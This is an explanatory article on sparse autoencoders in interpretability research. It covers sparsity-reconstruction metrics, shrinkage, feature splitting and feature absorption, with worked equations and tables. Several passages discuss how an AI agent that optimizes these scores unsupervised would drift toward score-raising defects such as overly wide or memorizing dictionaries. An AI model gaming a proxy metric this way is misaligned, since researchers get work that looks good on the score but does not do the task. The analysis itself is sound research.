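# Pathologies of optimizing sparse autoencoders for sparsity and reconstruction

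## Sparse autoencoders and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal signals of a larger one. Each layer of a language model represents every token (a word or part of a word) as a long list of numbers, called an activation. The individual numbers often have no recognizable meaning. The SAE rewrites the list as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction stands for one concept. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain how a network computes its outputs.

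Researchers usually judge a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by how few directions it uses to reconstruct each activation and how closely the reconstruction matches the original. Both measures can improve while the dictionary, the full set of directions the SAE has learned, gets worse. This matters more when an AI agent (a language model that runs its own experiments) optimizes the measures and nobody inspects the dictionary.

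SAEs were still in use in 2026, when Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* called them "a valuable tool" and introduced a new variant. But the larger project of breaking whole models into interpretable components has lost priority. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team was turning to more directly practical problems, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team now favors work likely to help AI safety within 18 months.

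### Why the dictionary is larger than the space

Two hypotheses motivate the method. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in activation space, and the activation extends further along that direction when the concept is more strongly present. The superposition hypothesis adds that a network represents more features than the space has dimensions. This is possible because a high-dimensional space has a huge number of nearly perpendicular directions, and because most features are absent most of the time, so overlapping features rarely interfere. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, reproduced the effect in a toy network that had to represent 32 features in 8 dimensions, with each feature absent from 95% of inputs. The trained network dropped the 10 least important features and represented the other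 22 well. If real models do the same, the dictionary needs far more entries than the activation has dimensions.

Superposition is under dispute again. Cammarata's essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for neurons that seemed to do several unrelated jobs, and that people can study most neurons directly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. Neither rules out using SAEs, because many SAEs work on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, rather than on neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream.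 Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that a sparse, faithful and readable decomposition would be useful however the network itself is organized.

### One activation through the equations

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder. For an activation $x$ with $n$ numbers and a dictionary of $M$ directions, with $M$ much larger than $n$:

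$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f(x) + b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into $M$ values, one for each hidden unit, or latent. The function $\sigma$ sets most of them to zero. A latent with a value above zero is active, or fires. The decoder multiplies each value by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{dec}$, and adds up the results to give the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. The number $M$ is the width of the dictionary. It can be very large: Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4. Training adjusts the weights to make this loss small, on average over many activations:

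$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. $S$ is a penalty on solutions that are not sparse, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

A made-up example with two dimensions and three latents shows how the parts work. Let $x = (3, 4.5)$, and let the decoder directions be $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, each of length 1. The encoder uses the same three directions, and all biases are zero. Before applying $\sigma$, the encoder computes 3 for $a$, 4.5 for $b$, and 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4.5 = 5.4 for $c$.

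If all three latents fired at those values, the decoder would return (6.24, 8.82), about twice the target of (3, 4.5). Keeping only $c$ gives 5.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.24, 4.32), with a squared error of 0.24² + 0.18² = 0.09. Keeping $a$ and $b$ gives (3, 4.5), which is exact but uses two latents. With a penalty of 0.05 per active latent, the pair has the lower total loss (0.10 against 0.14). With a penalty of 0.2, $c$ alone does (0.29 against 0.40).

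Designs differ mainly in how they decide which latents stay on:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty: the encoder zeroes negative values, and the loss charges $\lambda$ times the sum of the remaining ones, which pushes many of them to zero.
- JumpReLU: each latent learns its own threshold, values below it become zero and values above it pass unchanged, and the loss charges for the number of active latents.
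- TopK: the encoder keeps the $k$ largest values for each activation and zeroes the rest, without any penalty in the loss.
- BatchTopK: the encoder keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so that $k$ holds only on average and some activations can use more latents than others.

Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, introduced JumpReLU SAEs. A small change in a threshold usually doesn't change the loss for a given activation, so training gets no signal about which way to move the threshold. They therefore estimated the effect on the average loss, using activations close to the threshold. Gao and colleagues criticized their own TopK design for forcing every token to use exactly $k$ latents, and BatchTopK addresses this problem. For that reason, *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) lists BatchTopK among the recent changes to how SAEs enforce sparsity.

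The L1 penalty can also fall without the latents becoming any sparser. Halving all the encoder's outputs and doubling the length of the decoder's directions halves the penalty, but the same latents fire and the reconstruction is identical. Researchers prevented this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1, or by multiplying each latent's penalty by the length of its decoder direction.

### Measuring an SAE

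L0 is the average number of latents active per input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$ over a test set. Because MSE depends on the scale of the activations, many researchers divide it by the error from always predicting the average activation. One minus that ratio is the explained variance. If activations lie at a mean squared distance of 10 from their average and the SAE's MSE is 2, the explained variance is $1 - 2/10 = 0.8$.

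Loss recovered measures whether the language model can still work with the reconstruction. The experimenter replaces the activation by $\hat{x}$ during the model's run and records how well the model predicts text, as a cross-entropy loss (CE, where lower is better):

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{CE_{SAE} - CE_{original}}{CE_{zero} - CE_{original}}$$

$CE_{zero}$ is the loss when zeros replace the activation. A perfect SAE gets 100%, and one that always outputs zeros gets 0%. This scale makes SAEs look better than they are, because zeroing the residual stream damages the model so badly that almost any reconstruction scores well. For example, Gao and colleagues' largest SAE recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss on this measure, but with that SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

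### Drawing and reading the frontier

No single SAE shows what a design can do, since an experimenter can always buy accuracy with more active latents. So researchers hold the model, the layer and the width fixed, train a series of SAEs with different values of $\lambda$ or $k$, and plot each as a point, with L0 on the horizontal axis and error on the vertical one. The line through the best points is the sparsity–reconstruction frontier. A design is better if its line lies below the other's at every L0. (When the vertical axis shows explained variance or loss recovered, better means above.)

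Bal gives a small frontier from the toy network with 8 dimensions, using dictionaries of 128 directions and averaging three training runs per row:

| Design | Setting | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 0.1 | 4.42 | 0.01427 |
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 0.03 | 7.90 | 0.00515 |
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 0.01 | 10.69 | 0.00334 |
| ReLU with L1 | λ = 0.003 | 14.68 | 0.00309 |
| TopK | k = 4 | 4.00 | 0.01064 |
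| TopK | k = 6 | 6.00 | 0.00166 |
| TopK | k = 9 | 8.99 | 0.00060 |
| TopK | k = 13 | 12.92 | 0.00031 |

The rows have different L0 values, so we have to interpolate to compare them fairly. At an L0 of 9, the interpolated L1 error is roughly 0.0043, about seven times the TopK error.

Width has to stay fixed because a wider dictionary makes low error easier to reach, whatever its latents mean. Gao and colleagues say that comparing MSE across widths is unfair for this reason. Differences in training compute also complicate comparisons. The Gated SAE, a design described below, takes up to 50% more compute to train than a plain SAE, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the plain SAEs 50% more latents to compensate. Some of their curves were still not smooth, which they attributed to difficulties in training, so a small difference between two points may only reflect those difficulties.

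### Shrinkage, a defect the frontier helped to remove

In the two-dimensional example, if only latent $c$ fires, with strength $f$, the squared error is 0.09 + ($f$ − 5.4)² and the L1 penalty adds $\lambda f$. The total is smallest at $f$ = 5.4 − $\lambda$/2. With $\lambda$ = 1, the latent fires at 4.9 instead of 5.4, so the reconstruction is too short. The representation is no sparser, since one latent fires either way. This effect, in which the L1 penalty makes active latents systematically too weak, is called shrinkage.

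Plain ReLU encoders have a related weakness. Setting $a$ and $b$ to zero in the example by changing only the biases requires lowering the biases to −4.5, and the same shift cuts $c$ from 5.4 to 0.9. A JumpReLU threshold of 5 sets $a$ and $b$ to zero and leaves $c$ at 5.4.

Shrinkage worsens the frontier because it raises the error without changing L0. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed the Gated SAE to reduce shrinkage by splitting the encoder into two parts. One part determines which latents fire, and the other estimates how strongly they fire. The sparsity penalty applies only to the first. They then measured the factor by which an SAE's reconstructions are too small, where 1 means no bias. This factor was close to 1 for Gated SAEs, while for plain SAEs it was below 1 and fell as $\lambda$ rose. Gated SAEs also had the better frontier at every site tested in three language models, and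 at many of those sites they needed half as many active latents for the same loss recovered.

TopK SAEs remove the cause of this shrinkage because their loss has no L1 term. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing which latents were active and then adjusting their strengths to minimize reconstruction error. The strengths rose on average in ReLU SAEs, as expected if the L1 penalty had pushed them down, but showed no such upward shift in TopK SAEs. Bal repeated the test on the toy network, where the strengths rose by 22.5% with ReLU and fell by 0.05% with TopK.

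The sources disagree on how much of the reconstruction gap comes from shrinkage. In Bal's toy setting, correcting the activation strengths closed 91.2% of the gap. Gao and colleagues found that the same kind of correction closed only part of it in language models. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues rescaled a finished plain SAE, they recovered only a small part of the Gated SAE's advantage, and they conclude that the Gated SAE had also learned better directions. This is a good argument for using the frontier between sparsity and reconstruction as a guide, because someone who fixed only shrinkage would have missed the better dictionary that came from improving the frontier further.

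### From a curve to a reward

An agent that designs and trains SAEs needs a single number to optimize, and there are several ways to get one from the curve of reconstruction error against L0. The simplest is to report the error at a fixed L0, as Gao and colleagues do when they compare designs at an L0 of 128. TopK can match a chosen L0 exactly, but other designs need interpolation between runs.

If an agent can choose its own L0 and is scored on a weighted sum of error and L0, the weight determines which L0 scores best. Among Bal's TopK runs, $k$ = 6 scores best with a weight of 0.001 per active latent, and $k$ = 4 scores best with a weight of 0.01. The toy network's true feature directions are known, so Bal could also count how many of the 22 represented features had a close match in the dictionary. All of them did with $k$ = 4, about half did with $k$ = 6, and 11% did with $k$ = 13, which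 had the lowest error in the table.

Using the area under the curve avoids relying on a single L0 but takes several training runs per score. It also gives more weight to the sparse end, where errors are largest. About 70% of the area under Bal's TopK curve lies between L0 values of 4 and 6. Averaging the logarithm of the error instead spreads the weight more evenly.

All of these frontier scores are easy to compute automatically and need no labels. A program runs held-out activations through the SAE and does some arithmetic. The alternatives take more work and are often less conclusive. Gao and colleagues had to assemble 61 labeled data sets to check whether SAEs had found known concepts, and they judged it extremely expensive to have GPT-4 test whether written explanations of latents were precise. Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 latents without telling them which SAE design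 each came from. The ratings favored Gated SAEs, but not by enough to establish a difference.

Reconstruction can also serve as a literal reward. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. The descriptions became more informative during training, even though nothing explicitly rewarded them for being readable or true. Unlike SAE latents, however, descriptions in ordinary language already have meanings when training starts.

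An SAE can, in principle, achieve the best possible score on sparsity and reconstruction while revealing no structure. Gao and colleagues describe an infinitely wide SAE that may use only one latent at a time. It can place a direction at every possible activation and so reconstruct perfectly at an L0 of 1. Nobody can build such an SAE, but a real one can partly approximate it.

Known defects can be grouped by whether an SAE with the defect scores higher than, lower than, or the same as one without it at the same width and L0. Shrinkage lowers the score, so an agent that maximizes the score will remove it without being told about it. If a defect leaves the score unchanged, the reward gives the agent no reason to avoid it, and whether it appears depends on chance during training. If a defect raises the score, the agent can be expected to produce it. Preventing such a defect means either accepting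 a lower score, as with Matryoshka SAEs (which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones), or changing the reward, for instance by using measures from the benchmark SAEBench.

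## Feature splitting, where one concept is divided among several latents

Widening an SAE's dictionary lowers its reconstruction error, but it also changes what the latents represent. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained SAEs of several widths on a one-layer transformer and looked for latents that fire on base64, which encodes arbitrary data as strings of letters and digits. The SAE with 512 latents had one such latent, the SAE with 4,096 had three, and the SAE with 16,384 had many more. They called it feature splitting when several latents in a wider SAE divide up what a single latent tracks in a narrower one.

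Of the three base64 latents, one fired mostly on letters and another on digits. The third fired on strings that decoded to ordinary text, a pattern the researchers didn't notice at first. Distinguishing letters from digits helps predict the next token because the tokenizer merges neighboring digits into one token, so the token after a group of digits will not be a digit.

Feature splitting resembles two other defects. In feature absorption, the dictionary has a general latent, but it fails to fire on certain cases that a more specific latent covers. In feature composition, one latent represents a combination of independent features, such as blue and square. Papers differ in what they call splitting. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) uses the term when the dictionary has latents for commas and for question marks but none for punctuation in general, and some papers treat composition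 as a kind of splitting.

### Why narrow latents score well

Suppose the activations for one feature come in two variants, (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2). A single latent with direction (1, 0) leaves a squared error of 0.04 every time. Two latents, one for each variant, leave no error, and still only one fires at a time. So the split lowers the error at the same L0 and requires only one extra dictionary entry.

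Composition lowers L0 instead. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a network that represents three colors and three shapes. A small SAE can represent these with six latents, two of which fire for each colored shape. A larger SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, so only one fires at a time, which halves L0 with equally good reconstruction.

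The features don't even have to be related. Let features A and B occur with probabilities $p_A$ and $p_B$, and together with probability $p_{AB}$. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, compare a dictionary that has one latent for each with a dictionary that adds a third latent for the pair and silences the other two when it fires:

$$L0_{\text{two latents}} = p_A + p_B, \qquad L0_{\text{three latents}} = p_A + p_B - p_{AB}$$

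The second is lower whenever A and B ever occur together, even if they do so only by chance.

### Detecting a split

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for splits in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. They used a concept with known answers, the first letter of a token. For each letter, they trained k-sparse probes, which are simple classifiers that use only $k$ latents, and measured each probe's F1 score. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if the probe flags most tokens that start with the letter and few that don't. They counted a split when adding one more latent raised F1 by more than 0.03.

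In one SAE with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105, adding a second latent markedly improved the probe for the letter L but hardly changed the probe for N. The L probe improved because latent 7657 fires on tokens starting with an uppercase L and latent 7112 fires on tokens starting with a lowercase one. Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 and 65,000 latents, splits were more common at lower L0.

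Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold after looking at cases like this one, where the jump was between 0.05 and 0.1. The method also needs labels, so it can find splits only in concepts that somebody has already thought of. The L example is ambiguous because an "uppercase L" latent is half of a split letter but also combines "L" and "uppercase", which would make it a case of composition.

### One latent for every input

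The limiting case of narrow latents is the infinitely wide SAE that Gao and colleagues described. It has a latent for the direction of every possible activation, and each latent uses its direction, scaled to length 1, in both the encoder and the decoder. All biases are zero. Given an activation $x$, each latent computes the length of $x$ times the cosine of the angle between $x$ and the latent's direction. This value is largest for the latent that points exactly along $x$, where it equals the length of $x$. A TopK rule with $k$ = 1 keeps only that latent, so the decoder returns $x$ exactly.

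This SAE's dictionary is only a list of activations. To find out what a latent means, we would have to look up the inputs it fires on and interpret that activation from scratch, which is the problem the SAE was meant to solve.

A commenter on the essay *Do sparse autoencoders find true features* objected that a one-layer encoder could not stop latents from also firing on neighboring directions, so many would fire at once. This is a fair objection to ReLU encoders, but it doesn't apply to TopK, which switches off neighboring latents however strongly they respond.

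The frontier between L0 and reconstruction error measures how many latents fire and how much error remains, but not how many latents the dictionary contains. If width can vary and extra latents carry no penalty, a useless dictionary scores best.

### Charging for width

Ayonrinde and colleagues propose to count bits. Imagine sending activations to somebody who already has the decoder. For each token, the message must say which latents fire and how strongly. With a dictionary of $D$ latents and $B$ bits for each strength, the description length is at most about

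$$DL \approx L0\,(B + \log_2 D)$$

A wider dictionary now costs something, because picking one latent out of a longer list takes more bits. With 7 bits per number, three ways of sending an activation of GPT-2 compare as follows:

| What is sent | Active values | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| The raw activation | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| The code of a typical SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
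| One latent for each possible 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues report 13,993 bits in the last case, but they multiplied $B$ by $\log_2 D$, whereas their formula adds them. The SAE still needs the fewest bits with the corrected figure, but by a much smaller margin. It also has the advantage of being inexact, since it explains 93% of the variance while the other two methods are lossless.

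The formula also leaves out the bits for the decoder, because a fixed decoder becomes negligible as the data grows. A dictionary with one entry per data point, however, grows with the data. For 300 million training tokens, it would need only about 35 bits per token by the formula, far fewer than the real SAE. But each entry takes another 5,376 bits to send, as many as the raw activation, so nothing has been compressed. Ruling out memorized dictionaries therefore requires either counting the decoder's bits or measuring error on new data. Ayonrinde and colleagues recommend the latter for small data sets.

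Description length also gives a rule for when to give a combination its own latent. If A and B each occur 10% of the time and are independent, they coincide 1% of the time. Two separate latents then take 0.94 bits per input. Adding a third for the pair raises this to 0.95, so it isn't worthwhile, even though it lowers L0 from 0.20 to 0.19. If A and B instead coincide 8% of the time, the three latents take only 0.69 bits, and the pair should get its own latent. This seems sensible, since a combination that common is close to being a concept of its own.

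Ayonrinde and colleagues tried the method on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, by comparing SAEs that had the same error on test images. The sparsest and widest SAEs had latents that looked like whole digits from the data set, while the least sparse had latents that looked like small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents resembled pen strokes that could be part of several digits.

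It is less clear that this carries over to language models. Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar measure, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, and found that it generally did not track how interpretable the latents seemed. SAEs with hundreds of active latents and a low error could score better on it than much sparser ones. The method of Ayonrinde and colleagues also has a practical drawback, because it selects among finished SAEs and so requires training them all first.

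### Whether splitting is a fault

Chanin and colleagues consider splits like the one in L "not necessarily problematic", because both latents are easy to identify and either level of detail may be the useful one. Bricken and colleagues went further and conjectured that an SAE with an unlimited dictionary would return an ideal set of features, and that smaller SAEs return blurred versions of them. On this view, splitting brings the latents closer to the ideal features, and a narrow SAE provides a convenient summary of them.

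Leask and colleagues tested whether such a set exists. They call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and moved latents from one SAE into another, which they call stitching. For each latent in a wider SAE, they found the most similar decoder direction in the narrower one by cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular). Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 mostly lowered the narrow SAE's error, because they carried information it lacked. Adding latents above 0.7 mostly raised the error, because the narrow SAE already represented the same information. Substituting these latents for their counterparts in the narrow SAE almost always lowered L0.

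Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest SAE, 657 were new relative to the smallest. One fired on the phrase "make sure", for which the smallest SAE had no similar latent. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features entirely, as well as blurring others together. Adding all the new latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%, roughly half of the difference between the two SAEs, so some of a wider dictionary's improvement comes from features the smaller one lacked.

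Leask and colleagues tested whether latents are atomic by training a meta-SAE, an SAE whose inputs are the decoder directions of another SAE. Its 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, reconstructed the 49,152 decoder directions of a large SAE, with about four meta-latents used per direction. A latent for Albert Einstein decomposed into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others, and a latent for rugby into sports, words starting with R and references to Ireland. Given only explanations of the meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width, which suggests that many latents in wide SAEs are combinations of concepts that narrower SAEs represent separately.

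The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein latent may well contain something specific to Einstein. The result also doesn't show that the model handles Einstein as a sum of parts. Bricken and colleagues discuss this problem for the word "the", which had hundreds of latents for different contexts. They acknowledge that the L1 penalty may have pushed the SAE toward latents that combine a word with its context. But a model with separate features for "the" and for physics could only add their predictions together, while a single feature for "the" in physics texts can predict the next noun more sharply. They expect that models use such combined features to some extent, in which case a few of these latents match features the model uses.

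Still, the case against one correct dictionary is strong. Leask and colleagues found that two SAEs of the same width shared 94% of their latents, so the learned dictionary isn't arbitrary, but it depends on the width. They advise choosing the width to suit the task. *MetaSAEs* (2026) describes a method meant to prevent composition during training, in which a small meta-SAE trains alongside the main one. The main SAE's loss penalizes every latent that the meta-SAE can easily rebuild.

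### Concepts without a last split

Some concepts may split indefinitely as SAEs get wider. Years, temperatures and colors vary continuously, and models often represent them along a curve or surface, known as a feature manifold. An SAE can cover a manifold with latents that each handle a small region, and a wider SAE can always use smaller regions.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied this in Llama 3.1 8B with five SAE designs. Ideally, a small, fixed group of latents would together span the manifold, the way two axes span a plane, but none of the designs achieved this. For calendar years, most designs had some latents for the last digit, which fired once every ten years, and others for the decade. Reconstructing a manifold well took many more latents than it has dimensions, and several of them overlapped. This fragmentation occurred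 even though all the SAEs explained more than 85% of the variance.

Splitting a feature among more latents can lower the L1 penalty. For example, if a feature's values lie on a unit circle and four latents point along it at right angles, a point halfway between two latents needs both at a strength of 0.71, which sums to 1.41. A latent that points straight at it needs a strength of only 1. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath trained ReLU SAEs on such a circle in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025), and the loss kept falling until the circle had dozens of latents.

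Their concern is that common manifolds could use up latents that rarer features need. They treat training as a problem of allocation. If feature $i$ occurs with probability $p_i$ and gets $n_i$ latents, the SAE should minimize

$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i) \quad \text{with} \quad \sum_i n_i = N$$

where $L_i$ is the loss that remains on that feature and $N$ is the width. An all-or-nothing feature needs one latent and has no use for a second, so $N$ latents capture the $N$ most common features. For a manifold, $L_i$ may fall slowly, as $n^{-\beta}$. Let the feature frequencies fall as $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ and all features are manifolds of this kind, the number of features that get any latent grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha$ = 0.5 and $\beta$ = 0.05, ten times as many latents find only about five times as many features. In one simulation a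 single manifold was enough to do the damage: an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features.

Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs behave this way, and some of their evidence suggests they don't. When the points on a synthetic manifold also varied in length, as features in real models seem to do, the loss stopped improving at about two latents per dimension. Heavy tiling should also produce many nearly identical decoder directions, but Michaud and colleagues found few in Gemma Scope. Bhalla and colleagues did find real SAEs tiling manifolds, but with a modest number of latents for each, far fewer than it would take for a few manifolds to fill the dictionary.

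### What the score does with width

The GPT-2 SAEs of Leask and colleagues show how much width alone can buy. From 3,072 latents upward, L0 is almost constant:

| Width | L0 | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 42.4 | 1.89 |
| 6,144 | 43.8 | 1.63 |
| 12,288 | 43.9 | 1.46 |
| 24,576 | 42.9 | 1.33 |
| 49,152 | 42.4 | 1.21 |
| 98,304 | 43.9 | 1.14 |

Going from 6,144 to 98,304 latents cuts the reconstruction error by 30%, but it does not improve the dictionary by every measure. When Leask and colleagues used single latents to classify texts from eight data sets, accuracy did not rise steadily with the number of latents, and the pattern differed between data sets.

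At a fixed width, a latent used for a split or a combination can't be used for another feature. The allocation model of Michaud and colleagues lets us calculate this tradeoff in a simple case. Suppose each occurrence of a missing feature adds 1 to the loss, and each active latent adds $\lambda$. A latent for a new feature with frequency $p$ then lowers the expected loss by $(1-\lambda)p$. A latent for a pair of known features that occur together with frequency $q$ lowers it by $\lambda q$, because one latent fires where two did before. The pair latent lowers the loss more if $\lambda q > (1-\lambda)p$. With $\lambda = 0.05$, the pair must be more than 19 times as common as the new feature, but with $\lambda = 0.2$ it only has to be more than four times as common. Strong sparsity pressure therefore favors combinations even at a fixed width, which fits the finding of Chanin and colleagues that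 splits are more frequent at low L0.

Splitting also varies with SAE design. Cao and colleagues compared several designs at about 24,000 latents on GPT-2. Matching pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one after another, had the best reconstruction but did worse than plain TopK SAEs on splitting. Their own tree-shaped SAEs did better than TopK on both. At a fixed width, an SAE that scores well on the sparsity-reconstruction frontier can have much splitting or little.

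If width is not fixed, splitting and composition improve frontier scores, so we should expect an agent that maximizes those scores to build the widest dictionary it can. If width is fixed, a narrow latent improves the scores only when it reduces the loss more than a latent for the next missing feature would, and worsens them otherwise. A very low L0 target shifts that balance toward composition.

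## Feature absorption, where a general latent stops firing on special cases

If an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", both should fire on "short". Chanin and colleagues found that often only the "short" latent fires, which they named feature absorption. This latent's decoder direction includes the "starts with S" direction, so the SAE can reconstruct the activation equally well with one fewer active latent.

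| | General latent fires on | General latent adds | Specific latent fires on | Specific latent adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | all words with S | "starts with S" | "short" | "short" |
| With absorption | words with S, except "short" | "starts with S" | "short" | "short" and "starts with S" |

After absorption, each latent's encoder and decoder no longer match. The general latent's decoder direction is still exactly "starts with S", so anyone who identifies the latent by that direction will mistake it for a complete S detector. But its encoder now has a negative component along "short", which stops it from firing on that word. The specific latent's encoder responds only to "short", while its decoder adds both the "short" and "starts with S" features. Chanin and colleagues suggest using this asymmetry to detect absorption, though they warn that it may have other causes.

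*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" differently, to mean that latents for apple, banana and pear collapse into a single fruit direction. The general latent replaces the specific ones, which is almost the reverse of what happens with "short". The paper distinguishes this from the missed cases that Chanin and colleagues measure, and this section covers only the missed cases.

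### A proof that absorption lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss in a simple setting. Call the general feature $f_1$ (the parent) and the specific one $f_2$ (the child). The proof assumes that all features are orthogonal and have length 1, and that each is either absent or present with strength 1. It also assumes a strict hierarchy, so $f_2$ never occurs without $f_1$. Both occur together with probability $p_{11}$, and $f_1$ occurs alone with probability $p_{10}$. The SAE has a ReLU encoder, no biases and an L1 penalty. Its other latents represent the other features perfectly, so we can ignore them.

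The two latents for $f_1$ and $f_2$ have these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

$$e_1 = f_1 - \delta f_2, \quad e_2 = f_2, \quad d_1 = f_1, \quad d_2 = f_2 + \delta f_1$$

The number $\delta$ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption). For each possible input, we can compute what the latents do:

| Input | Probability | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
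| $f_1 + f_2$ | $p_{11}$ | $1 - \delta$ | 1 | $(1-\delta)f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ |
| $f_1$ | $p_{10}$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| neither | $1 - p_{11} - p_{10}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reconstruction error is zero for every $\delta$, because latent 2 adds exactly as much of $f_1$ as latent 1 leaves out. The average sum of the latents' values, which the L1 penalty charges for, is

$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10}$$

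This sum falls as $\delta$ rises, as long as the child ever occurs. Let the parent occur in 25% of inputs and the child in 5%, so that $p_{11} = 0.05$ and $p_{10} = 0.20$. The sum is then 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption.

The pair contributes 0.30 to L0 at any $\delta$ below 1, because both latents fire on $f_1 + f_2$, however weakly the first one does. The contribution drops to 0.25 only at $\delta = 1$. The L1 penalty therefore pushes training steadily toward absorption, while L0 does not improve until absorption is complete.

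This result depends on the strict hierarchy. Because the child never occurs without the parent, there are only two kinds of input, the parent alone and both features together, and each latent can match one of them exactly. Independent features would add a third kind, the child alone, which a fully absorbed latent 2 would reconstruct as $f_1 + f_2$, with a squared error of 1.

### What the proof leaves open

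The decoder direction $d_2$ is longer than 1 when $\delta$ is above zero, and reaches a length of 1.41 at full absorption. So the proof lets the SAE lower its L1 penalty by lengthening a decoder direction, which fixed-length directions normally prevent. If we shorten $d_2$ to length 1, latent 2 has to fire at $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ to compensate, and the sum becomes

$$p_{11}\left(1 - \delta + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}\right) + p_{10}$$

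This still falls steadily as $\delta$ increases, but from 0.30 to 0.271 rather than to 0.25. So about two fifths of the saving in the original proof comes from the longer vector.

The proof also covers only one family of weights, but a short argument shows that no other weights can do better if reconstruction is exact and decoder directions have length 1. By the triangle inequality, the values of the active latents must sum to at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. Full absorption reaches this minimum for both $f_1$, which has length 1, and $f_1 + f_2$, which has length 1.41. This argument applies to a parent and child in isolation, whereas a real activation contains dozens of features at once, at varying strengths, and a real SAE reconstructs it with some error.

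Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* that if an encoder can give each general concept, such as dogs, its own latent, then some encoder can also produce the absorbed pattern, in which border collies have a separate latent and the dog latent fires only on other breeds. They connect such patterns to partial minima, where changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. Training could therefore get stuck in absorption even when a solution with a lower loss exists. The theorem does not establish how often this happens, or whether the absorbed pattern has the lower loss.

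### Absorption in toy data

Chanin and colleagues also trained SAEs on synthetic data, where the true features are known. The data had four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions, one present in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each, and the SAE had four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four, with matching encoder and decoder directions. The researchers then made one of the rare features occur only when the common one did, without changing how often the rare feature occurred. This produced full absorption between the latents for those two features and left the other two latents intact. Since nothing else had changed, this hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

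Next they let the parent's strength vary around 1, which is more realistic:

| Parent strength | Child strength | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

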